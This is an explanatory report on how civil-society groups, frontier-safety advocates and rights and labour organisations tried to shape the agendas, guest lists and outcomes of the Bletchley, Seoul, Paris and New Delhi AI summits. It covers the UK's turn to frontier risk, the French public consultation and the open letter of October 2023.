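# Civil-society safety advocacy around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

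## The summits and the groups that tried to influence them

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), the first at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and the others in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Geneva will host a fifth in June 2027. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with executives of the large AI companies, scientists, and a varying number of people from civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as charities, campaign groups, unions and think tanks. Many of these organisations have tried to influence who attends, what the agenda covers and what governments and companies promise. Some worry mostly about extreme risks from the most advanced systems, others about harm that AI already does to workers and citizens, and the two camps have often disagreed about what the summits should focus on.

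### A meeting that belongs to its host

The annual UN climate conferences rest on a treaty that created a permanent secretariat to convene them under standing rules. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford-led memo of January 2025, points out that the AI summits began as meetings with no formal organisation behind them. They have no founding treaty or standing secretariat, and countries settle who hosts next case by case. The UK used Bletchley to line up South Korea and France as the next hosts. Switzerland declared its interest in hosting in late January 2026, and the Swiss government dates the agreement on Geneva to a meeting in New Delhi three weeks later between its president and India's prime minister. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host in 2027 and hold the 2028 summit, though *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan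 and colleagues, 2026) still described that plan as unconfirmed in April 2026.

The summits have no rulebook, so the host decides nearly everything, including the name, the programme, the guest list and the first draft of whatever governments will sign. In practice, a few officials are in charge. For Bletchley they were Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representatives. For Geneva, the Swiss have appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. An advocacy group has to persuade these officials or the ministers above them, then start again in another country for the next summit. The host cannot make other governments sign, which is the one firm limit on its power.

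The Oxford-led memo credits the summits' loose structure with drawing in presidents and prime ministers, since a leader who can shape a summit around national interests has a reason to work for its success. The same looseness has let the summits drift, with the main focus of each largely following the host's priorities. Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in an update under the same title, found the informal structure still in place and renewed the call for a durable secretariat.

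| Place and dates | Host | Official name | Size | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Cap of 100 people; 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration; a plan for testing new models; commission for a scientific report |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea with the UK | AI Seoul Summit | Broadly the same governments; leaders met by video | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); safety commitments from 16 companies; plan for a network of safety institutes |
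| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | Paris Statement (61 signatories, without the US and UK); €109 billion of investment pledges for France |
| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Open to the public | New Delhi Declaration (91 countries and organisations) |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | Not yet known | Theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

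Most of the attendance and signature figures for the first three summits come from *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary by the Washington think tank CSIS. Official and academic accounts give a count of 28 or 29 for Bletchley, depending on whether they include the EU and the host. The New Delhi total comes from the news agency IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) and includes both states and international bodies.

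The summits' official names changed along with their purpose. According to Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, Bletchley dealt only with the safety of advanced AI, Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris had five workstreams, with safety as one part of the trust workstream. New Delhi then focused mainly on development and access to AI.

### What a summit produces

Four kinds of output recur, and they differ in who has to agree to them.

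A summit declaration is a text that governments sign but that does not legally bind them (the French called theirs a statement). At Bletchley the signatories, including China and the United States, accepted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, poses particular safety risks. The minister's report to the House of Lords, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists the dangers that those present thought most pressing: misuse, sudden leaps in capability, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. Later texts moved away from this list, and each camp has seen its main concern neglected in one of the declarations. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, found no substantial safety commitments in the French text, while Hickok and colleagues fault the Indian one for neglecting human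 rights and for having no means of tracking what signatories do.

Companies can make safety promises without any government signing them. Before Bletchley, the UK encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and seven did, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It centers on risk thresholds, which are stated levels of risk or capability beyond which the company may not develop or release a model without further safeguards. Velasco argues that a forum built mainly for states, such as the G7, could not have produced these promises.

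The third output is a scientific assessment. At Bletchley, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a "State of the Science" review, advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries. An interim version came out at Seoul, and the full International AI Safety Report followed a week before the Paris summit. It gathers evidence on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong, and leaves policy to governments.

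Safety institutes are the most solid of the four, since they have staff and budgets. They are government bodies that test models and do research but cannot regulate. The UK and the US set up the first two around the time of Bletchley, and at Seoul ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network. The summits' share of the credit is less clear. Velasco notes that the first institutes were announced before the first summit opened, and the UK already had a Frontier AI Taskforce, which gave demonstrations at Bletchley. The summit may have given officials a deadline for something they wanted to do anyway.

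### Two families of groups

The frontier-safety groups are organisations mainly concerned with extreme risks from the most capable models. The best funded of those that follow the summits is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit founded in 2014 that wants governments to set safety standards and coordinate across borders. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* reports 2025 spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Most of the money comes from one 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or firms trying to build artificial general intelligence.

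ControlAI, in London, campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, and focuses on members of parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that urges donors to give the group more, credits it with leading two House of Lords debates and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026. PauseAI, which organizes street protests, wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems and states its goal as "Mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". It has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024, and its charity status makes gifts to it tax-deductible. Two smaller non-profits work from France. SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk, and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, does research, teaching and policy work.

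Some think tanks share these groups' interest in advanced AI but deal with summit hosts more as advisers than as campaigners. The main one is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, which ran a conference with the UK's safety institute in November 2024 where companies reported on their frameworks.

The rights and labour groups focus on present harms to workers, citizens and communities. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of unions in England and Wales, is funded by its member unions' fees and wants legal protection for people whose employers use AI to hire, monitor or dismiss them. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation funded by individual supporters and grants, campaigns on privacy, surveillance and free expression. Connected by Data, a much smaller British group, wants communities to have a say in how others use data about them. Amnesty International,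 based in London and funded mostly by members and individual donors, campaigns for binding AI rules grounded in human rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body established by the Nuffield Foundation, supplies much of the evidence that the other groups use.

Outside Britain, these groups include Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, and the Global Network Initiative, where Hickok and her co-authors' article partly originated. The Initiative is an awkward fit because its members include technology companies as well as charities and academics.

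Foundations fund much of the rights work. European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes a pool, backed by the Hewlett Foundation among others, that makes grants to groups working on AI, social justice and democracy. The pledge is less than a quarter of what FLI spent in 2025. Rights groups as a whole are larger than FLI because they include Amnesty, which is far larger on its own but also works on many other causes.

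### Where they agree and where they part

Both families want someone other than the developer to test AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks for safety standards with oversight, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has looked to medicines regulation as a model. Both families also want limits on company influence. FLI's *AI Safety Summits* warns that advanced AI could concentrate power in a few private companies, and Hickok and colleagues complain that the summits often resemble industry trade shows.

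Frontier-safety groups and rights groups disagree about which harms should come first. Frontier-safety groups argue that a catastrophe could be irreversible, that the technology is moving quickly, and that no other forum is devoted to the most capable models. Rights groups respond that discrimination, surveillance and job loss are already happening, and that a focus on hypothetical disasters favours the companies whose forecasts frame the discussion. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) argues that the earlier summits had narrow agendas and that New Delhi was right to treat AI as a path to development as well as a source of risk.

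The UK's official account of Bletchley records the dispute and says that work on one kind of risk does not exclude work on the other. That is true as policy, but it helps less at a two-day summit because, as Velasco observes, senior people cannot engage deeply with several workstreams at once.

The same disagreement reappears over the design of the series. The Oxford-led memo proposes a core track on advanced AI for about sixteen governments, with the major AI companies as observers, and a second track with wider participation on public benefits. It would concentrate political declarations in the core track. Hickok and colleagues ask for "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. The memo's design makes sense if the urgent task is a deal between the few states that matter to frontier AI, but it would leave unions and rights groups outside the track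 where most political declarations are made.

### When outsiders can act

A summit offers outsiders five openings, and the early ones tend to close before the public has noticed them.

Work on a summit begins with its agenda. The UK government published Bletchley's five objectives on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the event and about a week after its technology secretary held a roundtable with civil society groups. FLI published its own proposed agenda that month. Switzerland has started earlier for the 2027 Geneva summit. At its government's invitation, the foundation ICT4Peace ran a workshop for 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and submitted the resulting report on 13 April 2026, fourteen months before the summit. More consultations will follow, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

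Next the host draws up the guest list. The UK government published the confirmed attendees for Bletchley on 31 October, the day before the summit began, according to the update log on its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page.

Diplomats draft summit declarations through "sherpas", the personal representatives of heads of government. Outsiders rarely see the text, but they can publish a model declaration, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did before Bletchley, or brief a friendly delegation. The UK released the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's first day, so the wording must have been nearly final before the discussions began. Once the wording is settled, outsiders can still try to influence whether countries sign, as FLI did in Paris when it urged them not to.

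During a summit, groups in town can speak, lobby, protest or hold side events, which are meetings outside the main sessions, with or without official recognition. Paris had around 100 side events over some ten days. In New Delhi, Hickok and colleagues' side event drew more than 400 people, but civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were in the hall. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports the same exclusion at the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only.

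Advocacy groups face the least competition from officials in follow-up work, because no body is responsible for checking whether promises were kept. Outsiders can compare company frameworks with the Seoul text, publish scorecards, or press governments at home. Countries can also sign declarations late, as Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did with the New Delhi text in the days after the summit. By then the next host may already be taking advice on its agenda, so a small organisation often has to choose between pressing for the last summit's promises to be kept and trying to influence the next summit.

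## Shaping the agenda before a summit

Outside groups have tried to influence a summit's agenda in two ways before the host sets it. Before Bletchley, people worried about extreme risks from AI talked directly to the British prime minister's advisers, and some took government posts themselves. The British government made frontier risk the main subject of its summit. Before Paris, the French organisers backed an open consultation that drew more than 11,000 members of the public and over 200 experts. The French government took up a few of the consultation's ideas, mostly ones it seems to have favoured already.

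### Britain's turn to frontier risk

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy, on what it called a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. Clarke, in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, a Politico investigation from September 2023, notes that the white paper dealt with existential risk in the four words "high impact, low probability". By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a global summit on AI safety.

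Several public warnings came in between. FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote a widely read Financial Times article about a race towards "God-like AI" that could destroy the human race. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak at Downing Street to discuss AI (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed it, including the three executives who had just met Sunak. The next day, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) contrasted the statement with the government's light-touch policy. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when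 Sunak announced the summit, according to *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023).

The government then hired people who took these warnings seriously. It had set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, originally meant to build up Britain's own AI capability. Hogarth became its chair in June, its emphasis moved to safety, and the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's two organisers, also chaired the state research agency ARIA and advised the taskforce. That June he spoke at a London conference of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI risk. He urged them to seek government jobs, because officials did not know their arguments and few effective altruists knew how government worked. He also told them that hyping the apocalypse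 rarely persuades policymakers.

In July two British think tanks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and GovAI, published a paper with co-authors from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on regulating "frontier" models, including the option of licensing the most powerful systems. CLTR presented it in Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and to senior officials from the science department. By August CLTR's head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was arranging to work in that department one day a week before the summit.

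Civil society more broadly got the late-August roundtable with the technology secretary. The five objectives that the UK government published in early September were:

- a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for international collaboration on frontier safety
- safety measures for individual organisations to take
- joint research, including on how to evaluate models
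- a showcase of the good that safe AI could do

The summit would cover risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, such as easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity. Formal talks with other governments and some frontier companies began the same week, when the scope was already public. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament describes the objectives as building on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering", but the roundtable was the only part of that process visible to civil society as a whole.

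Later that month, in the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials explained that they had left out other harms because they thought existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could handle these better, and they did not want the summit to duplicate that work. The United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe were all working on AI at the time, so this was a reasonable division of labour. It reassured the rights and labour groups less, because the domestic process officials pointed to was the light-touch one that the March white paper had started.

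### Who advised the government, and who funded them

Clarke argued that a small network had steered this choice. She traced money from effective altruism's main funders, starting with Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up. Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, whose ARC Evals project tested whether models could cause catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center had also received $3.25 million from a fund that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had created. Both organisations were among four new partners the taskforce announced in September 2023, and a third had started with money from the foundation of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor with a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant, joined the taskforce as a researcher. One of his doctoral students had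 been advising the science department since April.

The same people had ties to the companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and one of its former directors, and Open Philanthropy had put $30 million into OpenAI in 2017. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, chaired its advisory board while leading long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged on its website that such dual roles required care over conflicts of interest.

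Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that focusing on frontier models gave the large companies that build them a reason to be in the discussions and drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Other critics were closer to the frontier-safety camp. Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected to placing staff from existential-risk organisations in government, arguing that people so closely tied to the bodies they want to regulate cannot claim to be neutral. Andrea Miotti, then at the safety company Conjecture and now head of ControlAI, called this regulatory capture and thought that closeness to the AI companies had made part of the movement subservient to them.

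The government denied that effective altruism had much influence on its policy and said Clifford was not a core member of the movement. Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that people in the movement had warned about AI before today's companies existed and that many grantees now supported strong regulation over industry's objections. Whittlestone said she too worried about companies dominating the discussion and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. Haydn Belfield, who worked at the same Cambridge centre as Kemp and identified as an effective altruist, pointed out that existential-risk groups had been petitioning the government for years. He doubted they had become better at it, saying, "I just think the world's gotten worse."

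Clarke shows that the grants, posts and meetings were real, but not that they changed any decision. Her account also seems inconsistent in places. She writes that effective altruists broadly want superintelligence at any cost, yet she ties the movement to FLI, which had just asked for a pause. The funding still matters, because an official who gets similar advice from several organisations with the same donors may mistake it for independent agreement. A minister who heard from the Center for AI Safety, CLTR and GovAI in the same month had perhaps heard only one school of thought.

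### Other explanations for Bletchley's focus

Sunak announced a safety summit in June. CLTR's briefing came in July at the earliest, and Whittlestone's secondment was still under discussion in August, so neither can explain why he chose safety. They may help explain how the subject narrowed from "AI safety" to "frontier AI", a term that was central to the July paper's proposal and that officials used throughout the September objectives.

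Company leaders had better timing, as the three chief executives met Sunak before the announcement. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. The companies also stood to gain, because a meeting about the dangers of future models and the measures companies might take was less threatening to them than one about liability for existing products. But a company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to want governments to describe its product as a possible catastrophe. Executives also did not need a safety agenda to be invited, since they were prominent guests in Paris, where safety was a much smaller part of the programme.

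Sunak's own conviction is the third candidate, and there is plenty of evidence for it from October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he was pressing other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". A week later he gave a speech on humanity losing control of AI completely, which Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought earned him the nickname "Dr Doom". Before the summit, Gill of the Institute for Government, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a doom-laden focus, but gave him credit for trying to lead in a field that matters to Britain. After the summit, Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* again treated it as the prime minister's personal gamble. But all this evidence comes from four or five months after the decision.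 Sunak may have held this view from the start, or he may have learned it from the people he had appointed.

The British prime minister also had an ordinary political reason to focus on extreme AI risk. Other forums already covered most AI issues, and no government had yet taken the lead on this one, so a prime minister looking for a distinctive role could have chosen it without any lobbying.

Belfield's remark best explains how these fit together. The existential-risk groups had spent years making the same arguments to the same government without getting a summit. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the public alarm of company leaders and famous scientists probably changed Sunak's mind. By then the network had built up, while nobody was paying attention, a supply of trained people ready to take jobs and a vocabulary that officials could use. Without the network, Britain might well have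 held some kind of AI summit in 2023, though probably with a looser subject. The network's influence also depended on who was in office. By November 2024 Keir Starmer was prime minister, and when his cabinet met to agree its own commitment to AI, the science minister introduced Hassabis as the guest.

### The consultation before Paris

France consulted the public and experts on the agenda for the Paris summit. Five organisations ran the process in partnership with the summit: the research university Sciences Po, through its Tech & Global Affairs Innovation Hub; the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure; the French Digital Council, which advises the government; Make.org, a company that runs online consultations; and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The public consultation took place on Make.org's platform, and The Future Society led the expert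 consultation.

Members of the public answered a single question: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Anyone could submit a short proposal, and others voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral. The consultation ran from mid-September to 4 November 2024. According to Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 people took part and cast 121,325 votes, about ten each.

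Published figures for the number of proposals differ. Make.org reported "more than 570" in its closing notice and 575 in its full report, which analysed the 502 that passed validation. Its online results page gives 649, with no explanation. The larger figure may include proposals that the organisers or sponsors added to start the voting. A job-training proposal on that page appears under the name Axa, and the insurer AXA was a sponsor. This explanation is a guess, and a participant could have chosen that name.

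Analysts then grouped similar proposals. An idea counted as popular if its proposals won clearly more than 60% support, and as controversial if support was under 55% and more than a fifth of votes were against. This left 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. The idea with the highest approval, at 86%, was to monitor AI's expansion and better define its role in society. Some of its 34 proposals were for human control over AI to prevent a possible loss of control. Common ethical rules and global governance came next with 85%, and stronger legal frameworks had 81%. Voters were divided over the largest group, 56 proposals to use AI to simplify paperwork, and over banning AI altogether. One proposal for a ban had 49% in favour and 39% against.

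These results are useful but limited. Participants were self-selected, and people aged 55 or over cast 53% of the votes although they make up 42% of the population. The organisers compared participants with French census figures, so the claim to have heard citizens worldwide is weak for this half of the exercise. The popular ideas are also broad. The 86% includes both people who feared machines escaping control and people who wanted teachers to keep talking to pupils, so a frontier-safety group and a union could each cite it as support.

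The expert consultation went into more detail, covering how governments could carry out proposals as well as what to ask for. In The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, the organisers count over 200 contributors from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific bodies on five continents. The combined exercise proposed fifteen deliverables under five priorities: global governance, shared safety standards, education, environmental sustainability and AI in the public interest.

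The organisers presented the results on 9 December 2024 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, before more than 100 people from governments, companies and civil society. In the joint announcement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* (2024), Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, thanked the participants but did not mention any of the proposals. She said she was glad that they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit".

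### What became of the proposals

The joint announcement names ten of the fifteen deliverables. The table compares them with the results of the Paris summit two months later, chiefly the Statement that governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's office and Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) both published the Statement. The last row is a demand from the expert consultation's November interim report.

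| What the consultation proposed | Nearest result in Paris |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI risks | No new panel; the International AI Safety Report, which dates from Bletchley, continued |
| New ways for civil society and the Global South to take part | No standing mechanism |
| Report card on companies' commitments | None |
| Clear thresholds for oversight | None |
| Global initiative on AI education and critical thinking | None in the Statement |
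| International task force on job disruption | Support for a network of observatories on AI and jobs |
| "GreenAI" leaderboard of models | An observatory on AI's energy impact, with the International Energy Agency |
| Mandatory, auditable efficiency standards | None |
| AI commons initiative | A public-interest AI platform, Current AI |
| Global charter for public-interest AI | A Paris charter on the subject, which a small group of governments backed |
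| Independent verification of AI models by third parties | None |

Governments agreed to funding and observation, but not to any measure that would grade companies or bind them. On the environment, participants had asked for a public ranking of models and compulsory standards, and governments welcomed an observatory instead. On jobs, a proposed task force became a network for sharing knowledge. One proposal was weakened before it reached governments, from a scientific "panel" in the joint announcement to scientific "cooperation" in The Future Society's own summary.

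The consultation probably did not create the public-interest platform, although the platform looks like its clearest success. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists Kenya, Germany and Chile among the platform's founding members. Make.org's own report mentions that a commission advising the French government had already proposed an international fund for public-interest AI. In November 2024, before the consultation's organisers had presented their final results, FLI was urging France to bring forward a foundation with a fund for small models. The consultation showed that people liked a plan France was already considering, which may have helped French officials raise money for it.

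The case of energy is less clear. Limiting AI's environmental impact was one of the popular ideas, though only ten proposals raised it. France was also courting investors in data centres, which gave it its own reasons to discuss electricity. Both the public's wishes and France's interests favoured some result on energy, and the one they got required little commitment.

Some of the failures may have had more to do with other governments than with French indifference. Independent verification needs cooperation from the companies that own the models, most of which are American companies, and Donald Trump's administration had taken office three weeks before the summit. Bouverot's team could have favoured every item on the list but dropped those Washington was sure to refuse. The United States still did not sign the summit declaration.

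### The Future of Life Institute's Paris campaign

FLI appointed a full-time lead for the Paris summit, Imane Bello, instead of relying on the consultation. She ran a programme for French and English speakers, centred on a monthly breakfast meant to give experts and enthusiasts a space to exchange ideas (Bello, *AI Safety Breakfasts*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell was the first guest, and FLI published the discussion in August 2024, six months before the summit (Bello, 2024, *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*). Bello also wrote a newsletter about the summit, and FLI co-hosted a safety symposium at Sorbonne University where Russell and Yoshua Bengio gave talks.

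FLI made its formal demands in two documents, *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024), published on 26 November, and the final *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), published on 6 February. It addressed both to Macron and Bouverot and arranged its aims under Macron's three headings of science, solutions and standards. It asked for three additions to the programme: a session for independent experts to discuss how likely loss of control was, a live demonstration of dangerous capabilities such as persuasion in elections, and a joint test of one advanced model by two countries' safety institutes. It also asked the hosts to get companies to accept third-party verification, citing the expert consultation as support.

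The two versions differ little, and their eight recommendations to the French hosts are identical. The final version adds lines on the International AI Safety Report and on recent Chinese models, and it asks all governments to hold summits regularly and to consider the two-track format from the Oxford-led memo. On 6 February, FLI was still asking for companies to submit their safety frameworks "well ahead of the Summit", which began four days later. It was also still proposing Singapore as a future host, though India was already co-chairing the Paris summit and would host the next one.

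By then it was almost certainly too late to change the text. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft of the Statement dated 30 January, and its opening matches the final version almost word for word. On 31 January, Bello's *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025) listed what she expected the summit to deliver: a foundation worth €2.5 billion over five years, 35 showcase projects in fields such as health and climate, an agreement on the environment, and the presentation of the International AI Safety Report. Only the report dealt with extreme risk, and it was a legacy of Bletchley. FLI's final recommendations came too late to change the summit, but they were useful as a public record of what FLI had wanted and as a yardstick for the criticism that followed.

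The early start gave FLI an audience in Paris and a good knowledge of the host's plans. But its well-staffed campaign had to persuade officials, including Bouverot, who wanted the summit to be about something else. In 2023, a paper and a briefing had been enough because Clifford and Hogarth were already looking for arguments about extreme risk.

### Choosing a route and spotting a hollow consultation

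Access to officials works quickly and can determine a summit's whole focus, which no consultation in this series has done. It is available only to groups with contacts, staff to lend and officials who are already sympathetic to them. Most of the advice is given in private, so other groups cannot respond to it, and the groups that give it face criticism later when journalists trace the grants. The TUC or Open Rights Group could not have copied CLTR's method in 2023, because Downing Street was not recruiting from unions and digital-rights groups to plan the summit.

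Consultation is open to everyone and leaves a public record, so groups can keep citing it after the host has lost interest, as FLI did with third-party verification. It also gives some protection against the charge that only insiders were heard. However, the host decides how the results are used. France's consultation fed working groups whose topics had been set before the results arrived. It asked the public about uses of AI for the common good, not which risks governments should limit, though many participants raised control anyway.

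A group can usually tell within a few weeks whether a host is using the results of a consultation. One warning sign in Paris was the official response, which welcomed the number of participants but took no position on any proposal. Participants had no right to a reasoned reply, which some civil society groups now demand. Another warning sign was the calendar, since the organisers reported on 9 December and a nearly complete draft existed by 30 January. Any proposal without an official sponsor by the new year had little chance.

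The best test of a consultation's influence is to write down the host's plans before it opens and compare them with what the host adopts. If everything adopted was already planned, the consultation probably did little more than gain support for the host's plans. Even then, the host might have had good reasons for rejecting other proposals, and a group that wants to know has to ask about specific ones while the text is still open. In Paris, a direct question in December about independent verification would have forced the envoy's office to defend a refusal or conspicuously fail to answer. Either would have given campaigners two months to take the proposal to another government.

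## Getting invited to Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

An invited group can raise objections with ministers and company heads in person, in front of other governments, which private advice and consultations do not allow. The host chose the guests at each of the first three summits, and each time some of the groups left out protested publicly in the last few days before the opening.

### A hundred places at Bletchley

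The UK government planned for around 100 people at Bletchley, partly for practical reasons. Matt Clifford, one of its two organisers, wrote on X that the venue was small and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting, unlike the UN climate conferences. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported that he meant to admit only companies that were "building the most powerful models", although many start-ups and investors wanted to come. He denied that he was trying to "pull up the drawbridge" and said the aim was to scrutinise firms whose systems might be dangerous. The government planned to limit the other invitations to people who had already thought about frontier AI. Others could give their views at events beforehand.

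For weeks nobody outside the government could check how the organisers applied these tests, because the list of attendees came out only on the eve of the summit. About a fortnight before the summit, The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, asked the science department who was coming. Officials replied that it was entirely normal not to confirm attendees so far in advance, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*.

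The UK government's list named 120 governments and organisations besides the UK itself: 27 governments, 7 international bodies, 40 entries under industry and 46 under academia and civil society. One delegate from each would have exceeded the planned hundred. The "academia and civil society" heading was broad, covering Stanford University and Open Philanthropy as well as the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against bias in facial recognition and similar systems.

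The table groups the 46 entries by type of organisation and main work on AI. Universities, academies, research institutes and state or intergovernmental bodies form one group, whatever they study. An independent organisation counts as a frontier-safety group if the AI work it does or funds is mainly about extreme risks. It counts as a rights or labour group if its AI work is mainly about present harms to workers, citizens and communities. Everything else goes under "other".

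| Type | Entries | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, research institutes and public bodies | 27 | Among them Oxford, Stanford, the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights |
| Frontier-safety groups | 7 | Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
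| Rights and labour groups | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation |
| Other | 7 | Brookings, Carnegie Endowment, Cohere for AI, Collective Intelligence Project, Partnership on AI, RAND, Real ML |

Several of these placements are debatable. The government put Apollo Research and Conjecture under industry, though both work on AI safety, and counting them as frontier-safety groups would raise that total to nine. The African Commission and the Collective Intelligence Project could reasonably be counted as rights groups, which would make seven. The list names only organisations, so a university entry might represent someone from either camp or neither.

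None of these changes alters the main result. Nearly three in five of the "academia and civil society" entries were academic or public bodies. Frontier-safety and rights groups had about a dozen places between them, with frontier-safety groups slightly ahead. Industry had eight entries for every rights group, and no trade union was on the list.

The industry entries also fit badly with Clifford's rule. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40, and the rest included trade bodies such as techUK. Half of the 40 were based in the United States. The guests included the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, the German defence start-up Helsing, Sony, Salesforce and Palantir, none of them an obvious builder of the most powerful models. The organisers may have had sensible reasons, since chipmakers such as Nvidia know who is buying computing power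 and security firms know something about misuse. But once the organisers had stretched the rule for companies, lack of space could no longer explain why they invited no unions.

### The open letter of 30 October 2023

The TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated an open letter to Rishi Sunak, which they released two days before the summit. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and several large union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* puts the membership of the American AFL-CIO at 12.5 million, the European Trade Union Confederation at 45 million and the International Trade Union Confederation at 191 million. The signatories also included Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the British government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge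 professor of machine learning and former interim chair of a government advisory board on data ethics.

In the full text, published by the TUC, the signatories told Sunak that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". They also said the summit focused too much on remote existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. They contrasted these risks with harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm, being unfairly assessed for a loan because of a postcode, or living under biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predictive policing.

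Who was invited and what was discussed were separate problems, though the press and the signatories often treated them as one. A government could invite unions and still discuss only loss of control, or discuss automated dismissal without inviting them. The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and they asked for an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and in whatever followed it. They did not ask Sunak to drop frontier risk.

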